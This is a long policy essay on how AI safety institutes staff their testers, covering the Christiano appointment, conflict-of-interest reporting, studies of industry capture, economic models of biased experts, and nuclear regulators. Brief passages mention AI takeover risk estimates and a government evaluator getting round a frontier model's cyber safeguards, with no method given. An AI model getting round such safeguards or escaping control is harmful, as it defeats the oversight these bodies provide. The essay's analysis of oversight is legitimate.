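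The US AISI planned to give research grants to outside organisations, and the members wanted to know how it would choose them. *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023), from the office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, quotes their complaint that findings in the field were often "self-referential", meaning that researchers mostly built on one another's work without outside experts' criticism to improve it. The members added that researchers disagreed about the field's scope and basic definitions, and warned that good tests might take years to develop. They expected NIST to hold safety researchers to the same standards as anyone else who takes federal research money. Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023) reports that the members wanted to avoid paying for invalid evaluation methods or for research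 that companies kept secret.

VentureBeat later reported that the worry about transparency centred on a possible grant to RAND. The passages the signatories released mention neither RAND nor effective altruism.

This is a better criticism than most of the others because it concerns methods rather than people's backgrounds. If a small group of researchers invents the tests, reviews them and then joins the government to run them, an error they all share could go uncorrected for a long time. But the members wrote before the institute had a director, so they were warning about a risk to its priorities, with no results to assess. Defenders of the field could answer that any new subject starts with a few people citing each other, and that NIST's long experience of measurement equipped it to provide outside criticism. Some NIST employees apparently feared that NIST would adopt the field's habits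 instead.

### The appointment of Paul Christiano

Paul Christiano was better qualified to test frontier models than almost anyone. He ran the language-model alignment team at OpenAI, and he pioneered reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. He left in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the nonprofit that started ARC Evals.

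His beliefs about AI were also well documented. On a 2023 podcast, he put the chance of an AI takeover that kills people at 10 to 20 percent and said the overall chance of "doom" might be nearer 50 percent soon after AI systems reach human level, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute*. Headlines tended to omit the condition that AI first reach human level. The figures were his personal judgement, and no existing data could confirm or refute them.

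In March 2024 VentureBeat reported that NIST was about to give Christiano a senior, non-political job at the US AISI, and that staff members and scientists had threatened to resign over it. They feared that his association with effective altruism and longtermism would compromise the institute's objectivity. VentureBeat cited at least two anonymous sources with direct knowledge. One of them alleged that officials had rushed him through the hiring process and kept it quiet. The appointment reportedly came directly from the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo.

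VentureBeat did not say how many people had threatened to leave, or whether its sources worked at NIST. It asked Raimondo, Christiano and the institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, for comment, but had received no reply when it published.

Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, defended the choice of Christiano. He told VentureBeat that Biden's executive order required the institute to work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, for which Christiano was "extremely qualified". That seems a little generous, since Christiano's record was in machine learning rather than weapons, but the institute also needed someone who knew how to test what a model could do. Kaushik also pointed out on X that the order's deadlines required quick hiring.

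But he also sympathised with the staff. He said that NIST had always done careful, well-grounded measurement, and that testing general-purpose models for hypothetical risks was unfamiliar work. He thought Raimondo should reconsider the appointment if it would make the agency's best scientists leave.

Raimondo went ahead with the appointment, announcing Christiano as head of AI safety on 16 April along with four other new leaders, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. In that statement she called the group "the best in their fields" and did not address the reported threats. The others were a specialist in how people and AI work together, a Commerce Department official, a Stanford scholar and a former White House adviser. Christiano's job was to design and run tests of frontier models, focusing on capabilities that mattered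 for national security.

Ars Technica's report on the announcement, as Slashdot quotes it, described the staff's opposition as a rumour and mentioned only threats to resign. Neither Ars Technica nor VentureBeat reported that anyone had left. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* nevertheless treated the fast-tracked job at the institute as part of a wider pattern, alongside RAND's role in the executive order and its $25 million from Open Philanthropy.

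The case leaves no doubt about Christiano's beliefs, and it suggests that some people close to NIST thought those beliefs disqualified him. It offers much less evidence about whether they shaped the institute's priorities, since the president's order had already directed the institute towards weapons risks before he joined. Nobody in this coverage accused him of distorting a result, and in April 2024 he had not yet had an opportunity to do so. Whether his views affected the work afterwards has to be judged from the institute's tests, not from his podcast interviews or his colleagues' fears.

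### The Citizens' investigation of the UK taskforce

Christiano had already featured in a British version of the same argument. Shortly before the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, The Citizens, a journalistic nonprofit, examined people connected with the Frontier AI Taskforce. It described the group as "riddled with conflicts of interest" and blamed Big Tech and effective altruism for the summit's focus on distant catastrophe. Byline Times published a shorter version, *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*.

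The Citizens profiled four people. In 2017, Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million. At the time, Christiano worked for OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy and lived with its executive director, Holden Karnofsky. By 2023, Karnofsky was advising ARC, one of the taskforce's partner organisations. David Krueger, whom the taskforce recruited from Cambridge, had received about $2.3 million from funders linked to effective altruism.

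The other two had closer ties to industry. Matt Clifford was vice-chair of the taskforce's advisory board and the Prime Minister's joint representative for the summit. He had co-founded an investment company whose backers included the DeepMind co-founders Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Google had given about $10 million since 2016 to the Quebec research institute led by Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist.

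These are mostly facts about money and personal connections, and some deserve more weight than others. A partner organisation run by a government adviser is an obvious conflict of interest, and someone other than the adviser should decide whether to hire it. Krueger's grants matter less because grants to an academic usually pay for students and research costs, though Byline Times wrote that he had "personally received" the money. Google's support for a large public research institute is weak evidence of what the institute's founder thinks of Google.

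The Citizens also profiled only four people and gave no count for the whole taskforce, so its profiles cannot show how common such ties were. It did not trace any decision about testing to any of the four. The government pointed to its procedures. Ian Hogarth, the chair, shared responsibility with his department for dealing with his own conflicts of interest, and the taskforce had promised that all appointments would follow the department's usual policy. When Byline Times asked what this meant in practice, and whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI, the department did not respond. Its silence isn't evidence of wrongdoing, but it left the public unable to check whether Christiano still had that interest, which the department could presumably have found out by asking him.

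### The laboratories' access to ministers

Laboratories can also influence an evaluation body through the politicians who decide its purpose. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had access to two prime ministers from different parties. He briefed Rishi Sunak in 2023 on whether AI threatened human existence, according to the New Statesman (2026). In November 2024 he was the guest at a meeting of Keir Starmer's cabinet, where ministers agreed the government's commitment to AI.

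The 2023 briefing partly answers the question of who persuaded ministers to take catastrophe seriously, since the head of a laboratory was one of the people they listened to. Critics of industry can cite it as lobbying, and critics of effective altruism can cite it as the spread of an alarming idea. It shows that Hassabis had an opportunity to influence priorities, but not how much he influenced Sunak's decisions. Governments would also be foolish to plan for a technology without speaking to the people building it.

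In 2025 Sunak himself asked for official clearance to become a paid senior adviser to Anthropic, whose models UK AISI tests. ACOBA's *Business Appointment Application* (2025), a letter from the committee that advised on former ministers' jobs, records the request. Critics of the revolving door worry that officials who hope for such jobs could be more lenient towards AI companies while still in office. Sunak applied more than a year after he left Downing Street, and his application is weak evidence about why he created the taskforce.

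### Two studies of industry influence

Which individual cases come to light depends heavily on who looks for them, so a more systematic study should help. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how companies might capture US policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or influence over which problems governments take up. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten the capture of academic research and nine the management of information. Seven mentioned "cultural capture through status", in which officials defer to people whose status impresses them, and seven mentioned influence over the media.

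The prominence of agenda-setting matters because the evaluation bodies' main power is choosing what to test. Still, the counts show only how many experts mentioned a channel, not how often companies used it or whether it worked. The seventeen experts also share reading and acquaintances, especially in a field this small, so their answers may not be independent. The lead author was affiliated with RAND, which Cruz had accused of serving the AI companies.

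The experts mainly feared that capture would leave AI with no regulation, weak rules, or rules that emphasised some goals at the expense of others. Only the last resembles the ethics critics' complaint about catastrophe. Wei and colleagues recommended, among other things, that governments develop their own technical expertise and that AI research have independent funding. Defenders of the evaluation bodies can fairly cite the first recommendation as a reason to hire specialists, including from laboratories, because an official who cannot check a company's claims has to take its word for them.

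Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) covered more countries in a larger study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They listed 27 ways companies might capture AI policy, from bribery and lobbying to exaggerating what a technology can do, then looked for them in 100 news articles and recorded 249 instances.

The team drew 25 of the 100 articles at random from a collection its own experts had assembled while discussing capture. The other 75 were Reuters reports published around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations over the European Union's AI Act. Two researchers read each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. They then discussed their disagreements and left out anything they could not settle.

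The initial disagreement is large enough to make the exact total unreliable. The choice of articles also mattered. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the experts' articles but only 3 percent of those from Reuters, and the revolving door appeared in 24 percent and 5 percent respectively. A company's public complaint about unfair rules can count as an instance whether or not any official listens, so 249 instances do not mean that companies captured public bodies 249 times. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs.

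The figures most relevant to staffing cover only ten revolving-door cases, six in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. In four of them, the official still held a stake in a company while in office. The conflicts in these cases deserve scrutiny, but the cases concern public office in general and would have to be linked to an evaluation body's decisions before they could be blamed for its priorities.

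The study also recorded the arguments that accompanied the mechanisms. The two most common were that regulation stifles innovation, in 16 of the 100 articles, and that it creates needless red tape, in 15. Both are arguments for less regulation, so they fit the experts' fear of weak rules in the study by Wei and colleagues better than they fit the claim, made by both The Citizens and R Street, that large AI companies profit from public alarm. A company might still encourage fear of catastrophe in one meeting and complain about red tape in the next if it expected to shape the resulting rules. Reporters would learn of public complaints more easily than of what was said in private meetings.

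## Can hiring people with strong convictions be the right choice?

Most of the accusers treat a tester's convictions as a defect. Economists and political scientists have studied the same problem in other public bodies since the 1970s, and several think a government often has to accept bias to get expertise. Their models are far simpler than any real agency and none concerns AI, so how far their conclusions apply to AI evaluation bodies depends on which assumptions carry over.

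### Capture with and without payment

The best-known theory of capture does not depend on anyone's convictions. In "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that every industry has something to gain or fear from the state's power to forbid, compel, tax and subsidise. An industry has a great deal at stake in its own rules and can organise to shape them, whereas each customer loses only a little and may never notice. Stigler concluded that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation and benefits most from it. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, although readers now associate him with the idea. Fifty years after the article appeared, a reassessment in ProMarket listed five core weaknesses in the theory, the first being that its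 conclusion was too sweeping.

Stigler's theory fits the worry about capture by laboratories much better than the worry about capture by a movement, because someone who gives up a large salary to test models for catastrophic risks has no obvious financial motive.

In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2013), the legal scholar Kwak argued that the financial sector won over American regulators before the 2008 crisis partly by convincing them that deregulation served the public, a form of influence that requires no payment. According to ProMarket, he argued that regulators are more likely to adopt the views of people they see as part of their own group, people whose status they respect, and people they know socially.

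All of these could sway an AI tester in either direction. A former lab researcher may still think of the lab's staff as colleagues and also have friends at safety nonprofits. Some of the field's most admired scientists run AI companies, while others warn that the companies' products could lead to catastrophe.

Kwak admits that his theory of cultural capture is hard to prove. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), he wrote that regulatory decisions always have more than enough possible causes, and that it is hard to find data on things such as how many regulators' children go to school with lobbyists' children. In *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture* (2013), he wrote that the hard part was telling cultural capture apart from "plain old ideology", meaning regulators who act on their own view of the world.

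That difficulty is worse for the AI bodies. Kwak's theory describes officials who come to think like the people around them, whereas the charge against the evaluation bodies mostly concerns people who had made up their minds before they arrived. Paul Christiano had given his estimates of the chance of AI doom on a podcast the year before Gina Raimondo appointed him, so she presumably knew roughly what he thought.

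### Why the people who care become the experts

In *Slackers and Zealots*, Gailmard and Patty (2007) asked why any official would make the effort to become an expert. Much of what a good official learns, such as the details of a policy or how an agency keeps its records, is worth little to other employers. An official who learns it and then loses the job, or has no say in how the government uses the knowledge, may gain too little to justify the effort.

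Their model has a legislature, an official and two periods. The official is either a "zealot", who cares what policy the government ends up with, or a "slacker", who cares only about pay. The legislature cannot tell which. The game then runs as follows:

1. The legislature decides how much freedom to give a new official.
2. The official decides whether to bear the cost of becoming an expert, and then sets policy within the permitted limits.
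3. The official either tries to stay for the second period or leaves for a job that pays more.
4. If the official stays, the legislature looks at whether they became an expert and decides how much freedom to give them from then on.

Slackers, who don't care about policy, never become experts, because they expect to leave for better-paid jobs where the expertise is useless. Zealots will make the effort to become experts if they expect enough freedom to move policy towards what they want. This freedom therefore motivates only zealots. The legislature is willing to grant it because an expert can adapt policy to circumstances the legislature can't foresee, and this benefit may outweigh the drawback of the expert moving policy away from what the legislature wants.

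In the model, either nobody becomes an expert and everyone leaves, or only the zealots, the officials who care about policy, become experts and try to stay. Gailmard and Patty find no outcome in which a disinterested expert carries out the legislature's wishes, unless the zealots happen to want exactly what the legislature wants.

This result is very convenient for defenders of the evaluation bodies, but it fits some of the bodies' work badly. It holds only if at least some of the expertise is worth more inside government than outside. Gailmard and Patty say that the wider job market rewards people for learning portable skills. Skill at elicitation is extremely portable, and AI companies can pay several times what UK AISI does, so a person who cares only about money has a strong reason to learn it, perhaps at UK AISI, and then leave. Knowing how to brief a minister or work with an intelligence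 agency is closer to the expertise in their model.

For elicitation, then, the government's difficulty is keeping people rather than getting them to learn. In a related model of public agencies, Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016) found that the personnel policies that sort slackers from zealots are quite different when private employers value the expertise.

Even where the expertise is specific to government, the bargain with zealots can fail. Gailmard and Patty prove that nobody becomes an expert if jobs are insecure enough, if government pay is far enough below outside pay, or if learning is too costly. The same happens if the officials' aims are so far from the legislature's that it gives them no freedom. UK AISI's pay ceiling makes this failure more likely, and so does a posting of 12 to 24 months like the one it advertised in 2024.

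The last condition is that zealots must not be too common. If they are, each can take a better-paid job elsewhere and rely on a like-minded successor to do the work, because everyone who shares the cause benefits from expert administration no matter who provides it. A body with many applicants from one movement may therefore find it harder to keep any one of them.

The model also measures success by what the legislature wants, so it does not cover cases in which ministers themselves have picked up a mistaken idea from a laboratory or a movement. Neither the British nor the American body can block a release, so their staff's main freedom is to decide what to test and how. If Gailmard and Patty are right, that freedom is part of the reward for staff with strong convictions, which is uncomfortable because it is also the freedom that critics have most reason to fear.

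### When a hostile official works harder

*The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats* (Prendergast, 2007) argues that officials' strong feelings about the people they deal with can also improve their work. In its model, officials decide whether a client gets a benefit, and they decide more accurately when they put in effort that nobody can observe. They may care about the client to some degree or wish the client ill.

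Sympathy for the client helps only if the client wants an accurate decision. A patient wants heart surgery only if he needs it, so a doctor who cares about patients will diagnose them more carefully. Someone who has cheated on their taxes doesn't want the inspector to look too closely, so a hostile inspector has more reason to look than a sympathetic one.

The 2004 draft of Prendergast's article explains why complaints strengthen the case for hiring officials who are hostile to their clients. Clients protest about mistakes that harm them and keep quiet about mistakes in their favour, as shoppers do when they get the wrong change. Superiors therefore correct harsh mistakes more often than lenient ones, so an official's own care matters most in avoiding lenient ones.

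A laboratory is in some ways the client of an evaluation body. Suppose it gains equally from a mild verdict whether its model is safe or dangerous, and that safe and dangerous models are equally common. Careless testing hurts the laboratory when a safe model gets a wrongly harsh verdict, and helps it when a dangerous model gets a wrongly mild one. Suppose also that the laboratory's complaints get half of the wrongly harsh verdicts corrected, while only one in ten of the wrongly mild ones is caught. The laboratory then gains more from careless testing than it loses, so it prefers a careless tester. An evaluator who sympathises with the laboratory therefore has a reason to be careless, while one who distrusts it has a reason to take care.

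Tests of safeguards are different. UK AISI found a way around GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards and OpenAI then revised them, so the company evidently had some use for an accurate result. Under the model, a tester who wished the company well would be the better choice for such tests.

Prendergast assumes, however, that officials cannot slant their findings. The superior sees whatever information the official has, so bias changes only how hard the official looks. An evaluation body's staff can slant findings by choosing an easier or harder task and by deciding which result goes in the first paragraph of the report. Prendergast also assumes that an investigation can reveal the right answer. A minister can pay for a second test of an AI model's hacking skill, but no current investigation would settle how likely people are to lose control of AI in ten years.

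The draft also covers who applies for these jobs when employers cannot see applicants' real preferences. If those preferences vary enough, the job attracts the people the employer most wants and the people it least wants, while those in between stay away. Applicants at both extremes will accept lower pay because they value the chance to affect what happens to clients. At an evaluation body, one such applicant might be determined to find dangers that a company has missed, and another to protect the industry from exaggerated fears.

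Better pay gives people a reason to work hard to keep the job, but it also attracts people who want the job for the money, so average motivation can fall. Prendergast counts that as a drawback, but a government worried that its testers all believe the same things might consider it partly a benefit.

### What a biased expert's report is worth

Prendergast's superior at least gets to see what the official knows. Often a government has only the expert's word. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a decision maker can learn from a better-informed person who wants a somewhat different decision and can say anything at no cost. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found errors in the original proof and supplied a correct one. The theorem stands.)

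Suppose the true risk from a model is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. A minister wants the strength of the government's response to match the risk, and the loss is the square of the difference. Without an expert, the minister's best choice is 0.5, which gives an expected loss of 1/12, or about 0.083.

Now suppose an expert knows the true risk but always wants a response 0.1 stronger than the minister would want, and the minister knows this. If the minister believed whatever number the expert gave, the expert would add 0.1 to it. If the minister subtracted 0.1, the expert would add more, so no precise number can be credible.

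A vague report can be honest even when the expert wants the minister to respond as if the risk were 0.1 higher than it is. Suppose the expert says only "low" for risks below 0.3 and "high" for risks above it, and the minister responds with the middle of each range, 0.15 or 0.65. At a true risk of exactly 0.3, the expert wants a response of 0.4, which is equally far from both. If the risk is 0.25, the expert wants 0.35, and "low" brings the response closer to that. If it is 0.32, the expert wants 0.42, and "high" comes closer. The expert has no reason to lie because the two responses are too far apart for a small exaggeration to be worthwhile.

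Each range adds the cube of its width, divided by 12, to the expected loss. The ranges are 0.3 and 0.7 wide, so the total is (0.027 + 0.343)/12, or 0.031, which is much better than 0.083. A third range is impossible because each range must be wider than the one below it by four times the bias, here 0.4. Three ranges would therefore need a total width of more than 1.2, and only 1 is available. By the same rule, once the bias reaches 0.25, even two ranges don't fit, and the report carries no information.

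The minister could instead let the expert decide. The response would then always be 0.1 too strong, for a loss of 0.01. The table gives the expected loss for several sizes of bias.

| Expert's bias | Loss with the most informative report | Loss if the expert decides |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.003 |
| 0.10 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 0.20 | 0.061 | 0.040 |
| 0.25 | 0.083 | 0.063 |
| 0.30 | 0.083 | 0.090 |

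The minister does better to hand the decision to the expert than to listen to the expert's advice for every bias in the table except the last, where the minister would do better to ignore the expert. This comparison overstates the case for delegation, though, because the expert knows the truth and the minister knows the size of the bias. An AI tester's bias would be very hard to measure on such a scale.

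### Why checkable evidence changes the result

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the expert can lie freely. In another set of models, which *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces to 1981 articles by Grossman and Milgrom, experts can hide evidence but can't falsify it.

Now suppose the same expert, still with a bias of 0.1, can prove the true risk, and the minister knows the expert can. If the expert says nothing, the minister can assume the risk is zero. An alarmed expert wants to avoid that, so the expert discloses the evidence whatever it shows. The minister learns the exact risk, and the loss falls from 0.031 to zero. It would also fall to zero with a bias of 0.3.

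Silence is harder to interpret if the expert may have found nothing. Suppose the expert obtains proof only 80 percent of the time. The minister's best response to silence is then 0.42. The expert hides any risk between 0.22 and 0.42, because silence then produces a response closer to what the expert wants. The expert still reveals a very low risk, since even an alarmed expert thinks 0.42 is too strong a response to a risk of 0.1.

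The expected loss is now about 0.020. It would be 0.017 even if the expert hid nothing, because a fifth of the time the expert has no evidence to show, so hiding evidence adds only about 0.003. In this example, a government would gain far more from helping the expert find evidence every time than from switching to an unbiased expert who found it just as often as the current one.

Some of an evaluation body's evidence is nearly checkable. Anyone with the same model and cyber range could repeat UK AISI's ten attempts and count the successes. A judgement about whether that success would carry over to a well-defended company is much harder to check, and a forecast about loss of control is harder still. A tester's convictions should therefore have little effect on a count of successful attacks but could badly distort a forecast. Even a repeatable test gives limited protection if outsiders do not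 know about the tests the body ran but did not report.

### Disagreement as a reason to look

The expert in these examples receives evidence without having to work for it. In *Opinions as Incentives*, Che and Kartik (2009) studied an adviser who has to look for it. Their adviser and decision maker want the same thing, but they start with different guesses about the facts, and each knows the other's guess. The adviser chooses how hard to investigate. If the investigation succeeds, the adviser can show or hide the result but can't fake it.

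If the effort an adviser puts into finding evidence did not matter, the decision maker should choose an adviser who agrees with them, because that adviser would hide nothing. When effort does matter, an adviser who thinks the decision maker is wrong has an advantage, because they expect the evidence to show this and so have an extra reason to look for it.

For example, say the minister's best guess of the danger is 0 on some scale and the tester's is 1, and that each guess has a variance of 1, as does the test's error. Each person then moves halfway from their own guess to the test result, so their disagreement shrinks from 1 to 0.5. A tester who already agreed with the minister would value a successful test at 0.5, because it halves the variance. The tester who disagrees values it at 1.25. The additional 0.75 (1² minus 0.5²) arises because this tester expects the test to move the minister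 closer to what the tester considers the right decision.

If the results are private, the tester has another reason to work. The minister knows that an alarmed tester might hide a reassuring result, and so treats "we found nothing" as mildly reassuring. The tester doesn't want the minister to be reassured, and so works harder to have something to show.

Che and Kartik prove that an adviser with a slightly different opinion is better for the decision maker than one who agrees completely. When the difference is small, the adviser hides almost nothing but works harder. They don't prove that a large difference is better than none.

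Che and Kartik also advise the decision maker not to delegate the decision. If the minister in the example let the tester decide, the tester would no longer need to persuade anybody, and the value of a successful test would fall from 1.25 back to 0.5. Delegation was better in the earlier example because the expert already knew the truth. Evaluation bodies exist to find things out, so Che and Kartik's version seems to fit them better, and a body that can advise but not veto roughly matches their recommendation.

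Che and Kartik's distinction between opinions and preferences matters even more for the charge of ideological capture. Someone with a different opinion would agree with the minister if both knew the facts, while someone with a different preference would still want another decision. A tester who owns shares in a laboratory has a different preference, and has no particular reason to expect the evidence to persuade the minister. Che and Kartik find that a small difference in preferences need not help the decision maker, and in their numerical example it does harm unless it is quite large.

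On this account, a sincere belief that AI is dangerous is a better bias for a tester than a financial stake. But while expecting a catastrophe is an opinion about facts, longtermism is a moral view, and a longtermist might want a stronger response than the minister even if the two agreed on every probability. In Che and Kartik's terms, that is a difference in preferences, which more evidence will not remove.

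Opinions and preferences can reinforce each other or cancel out. A tester who wants strict limits on AI and expects the tests to support them works harder than one who wants strict limits but doubts that the tests will, but may also hide more. Given a wide enough choice, Che and Kartik would pick an adviser whose opinion and preference offset each other, so that once the evidence is in, the adviser wants the same decision as the minister and has no reason to hide anything. A former laboratory researcher who is frightened of the technology but would love to see it succeed comes fairly close to this. That is an argument for hiring some of the people whom critics of the laboratories and critics of the movement both distrust.

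The model depends on the minister knowing what the tester believes, which is a reason for staff to be open about their views. It also depends on the two disagreeing. The British ministers who founded UK AISI had already put loss of control on its agenda, so a tester who feared it had less need to persuade them. By this logic, a government that is relaxed about such risks should hire worried testers, and vice versa. But an employer that uses its mission to compete for staff will usually attract people who agree with whoever wrote that mission.

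### Depending on the companies or on one another

A government that hired nobody with strong views or a history in the field would still need to know what the models can do, and the people best able to tell it would work for the companies. Japan's nuclear regulators, for example, depended on company expertise in this way. In the numerical example, a company that wanted a response 0.25 or more below the minister's ideal could tell the minister nothing useful, and the loss would stay at 0.083. An alarmed expert on the government's own staff, with a bias of 0.1, would cut it to 0.031.

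The company could offer evidence instead of assurances, but that helps only if someone in government can interpret it. Che and Kartik assume that the decision maker can objectively judge what a result means. A ministry without testers often can't, which leaves it with little more than the company's word. Skilled staff are worth having even if somewhat biased, because they let the government check the company's claims.

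Contact with the companies also has uses. Reiss (2012), writing about American administrative agencies, argues that industry can help regulators avoid unintended harm. Reiss treats when close relationships serve the public as an empirical question, which scholars should investigate instead of trading accusations of capture.

The case against relying on committed experts gets stronger as a body hires more of them from one place. Suppose each expert's estimate of a risk contains the same bias of 0.1, plus an independent error with a variance of 0.04. The expected squared error is 0.05 for one expert, 0.014 for the average of ten and 0.0104 for the average of a hundred. It cannot fall below 0.01, because averaging removes only the errors that the experts don't share. If five of the ten leaned the other way by the same amount, the expected squared error would be 0.004, which is lower than for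 a hundred experts with the same bias.

The hundred would also be more convincing, because their estimates would cluster tightly around the wrong number. The House Science Committee had a similar problem in mind when it called AI safety research "self-referential". The models discussed so far don't capture this problem well, because each has only one expert at a time.

In *Tripartism*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1991) observed that the conditions that help a regulator and a company cooperate also encourage capture. The usual precautions, such as rotating staff and limiting their discretion, hinder cooperation. By Gailmard and Patty's reasoning, they would also discourage people from becoming experts. Ayres and Braithwaite instead proposed giving power to public interest groups, so that a third party could guard against capture.

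An outside group may itself be zealous, since people usually join one because they care about its cause. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, a critique of the proposal, objects that Ayres and Braithwaite do not take the many subtle ways interest groups exert influence seriously enough. A zealous group can still be useful if its convictions differ from those of the staff it watches. Such a group is hard to find for the AI bodies, because the outside groups that know most about testing frontier models, such as METR and Redwood Research, come from the same community as many of the testers. Groups concerned with discrimination or consumer protection would bring different convictions, but they would need access to unreleased models, which the laboratories grant voluntarily and could refuse.

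## What do nuclear regulators show about depending on outside expertise?

Nuclear regulators have had a similar staffing problem for much longer than the AI evaluation bodies. People learn how a reactor behaves by designing or running one, so a regulator that wants skilled staff usually has to hire from the organisations it oversees or from those that promote nuclear power. After nuclear accidents in the United States and Japan, official inquiries examined how far this had affected each regulator's judgement. The American regulator has since faced the opposite accusation, that it is too afraid of radiation.

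### The Atomic Energy Commission's two jobs

America's first nuclear experts mostly worked for the government or its contractors. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which Congress created in 1946, ran the nuclear weapons programme, and the government had a monopoly on technical data. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 ended that monopoly and made the growth of a private nuclear industry an urgent national goal. According to a history published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over the AEC's regulatory work, the act required the AEC both to promote commercial nuclear power and to protect the public from its hazards.

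The NRC's *History* page says the AEC tried to ensure safety without imposing requirements heavy enough to hold back the industry. Most regulators make this trade-off, but the AEC's commissioners were also responsible for the industry's growth, so a rule that slowed construction made them look worse at that part of their job.

By the early 1970s, supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that separate agencies should promote and regulate it. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and gave its promotional work to a new energy agency, which soon became part of the Department of Energy. Regulation went to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in January 1975.

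The law changed the mandate at once, but the staff stayed much the same because the NRC took over the AEC's regulatory employees. It also hired from the industry and from the nuclear navy, which had trained thousands of people to run reactors on submarines and ships. Two successive NRC chairmen, Lando Zech and Kenneth Carr, were retired vice admirals who had commanded nuclear submarines. The navy supplied experts who had never worked for a power company, although they had spent their careers in an organisation that depended on reactors. The closest equivalent for UK AISI is probably the intelligence agencies, which supplied some of its staff and an interim director.

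### What the Kemeny Commission found

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. President Carter appointed a commission to investigate, led by John Kemeny, a mathematician and college president. Its *Report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island* found that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was so preoccupied with licensing plants that it had not put overall safety first. One serving NRC commissioner said the agency was still "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry".

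The report explains one way this happened. When a safety problem affected several plants, the NRC labelled it "generic". Its staff could then finish licensing an individual plant without solving the problem, even if everyone agreed that it was serious.

The Kemeny Commission also saw "some of the old AEC promotional philosophy" in key officers below the top of the NRC. Congress had removed the promotional mandate more than four years earlier, so this is fairly direct evidence that staff can bring an outlook with them to a new agency. But these officers had learned that outlook in government, where the AEC had a legal duty to promote nuclear power, so the phrase describes loyalty to an old mission more than to a power company.

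Bad management had also done damage. The NRC's offices communicated poorly, the five commissioners were unsure of their role, and strict rules stopped them from talking to some of their own key staff. Recruits from elsewhere would have faced the same obstacles.

### Japan's dependence on its utilities

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power needed to cool the reactors at Fukushima Daiichi, a plant owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). Three reactors melted down. The regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power.

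Japanese ministries typically move their career officials to a new post every two or three years. An official could therefore go from promoting energy to regulating reactors and back again, and would rarely stay at NISA long enough to learn in depth how a plant worked, while the utilities' engineers could spend their whole careers learning this. Rotation also gave officials a reason to avoid conflict with the part of the ministry that promoted energy, because their next job might be there. Japan had a revolving door too, but most of the movement was from government to the utilities, where some officials took jobs after retiring.

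In December 2011, Japan's parliament, the Diet, set up an inquiry into the Fukushima nuclear accident, the first independent commission it had chartered. The commission's ten members included a seismologist, a chemist, two doctors, two lawyers and a resident of the affected area, and they held 900 hours of hearings, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*. Their report, NAIIC (2012), came out about six months after the inquiry was set up. It concluded that the relationship between the regulator, NISA, and the plant's operator, TEPCO, before the accident amounted to "regulatory capture".

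According to the commission, the utilities used their superior knowledge to press for delays and softer standards. For example, regulators had told the utilities that they need not plan for a long loss of all power at a plant, and had then asked them to write the justification. A regulator with enough experts of its own could have written the justification itself or found that it couldn't justify the decision. But a lack of expertise doesn't explain everything, because a regulator that asks for reasons after it has decided doesn't seem very interested in whether the decision was right.

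### The 2012 reform

Japan replaced NISA in September 2012 with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, an independent commission attached to the environment ministry. The law included a "no-return rule", which barred the authority's staff from moving to the parts of government that promote nuclear power. For the first five years, the rule allowed exceptions in special circumstances.

Most of the authority's first staff came from the bodies it replaced, so the rule mainly changed where officials could go next. It removed their fear of offending a future boss and gave them a better reason to become experts in regulation, since they could expect to stay. It may also have put off some able applicants unwilling to give up half of an official's possible career.

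The reform dealt with the lack of knowledge separately. In 2014 the authority absorbed the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization, which had done much of NISA's technical work from outside, and gained its specialists as permanent staff. In 2016 a review team from the International Atomic Energy Agency praised the authority's independence and transparency but urged it to attract more competent and experienced people.

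The Asia Pacific Initiative's *10-year Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2022) distinguishes two ways regulators use their expertise, "homework style" regulation and the "objective-driven" kind that it associates with the NRC. In the homework style, the regulator sets tasks, the company completes them, and everyone treats a pass as proof of safety. An objective-driven regulator sets a goal, such as protecting residents in an accident, and leaves the method to the company.

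Checking whether a company has met a list of set requirements takes less knowledge than judging whether an unfamiliar method will achieve a goal, so a regulator short of experts will presumably be tempted to rely on such checks. The company then has little reason to think about any danger the list leaves out.

### Executive Order 14300 and the charge of too much caution

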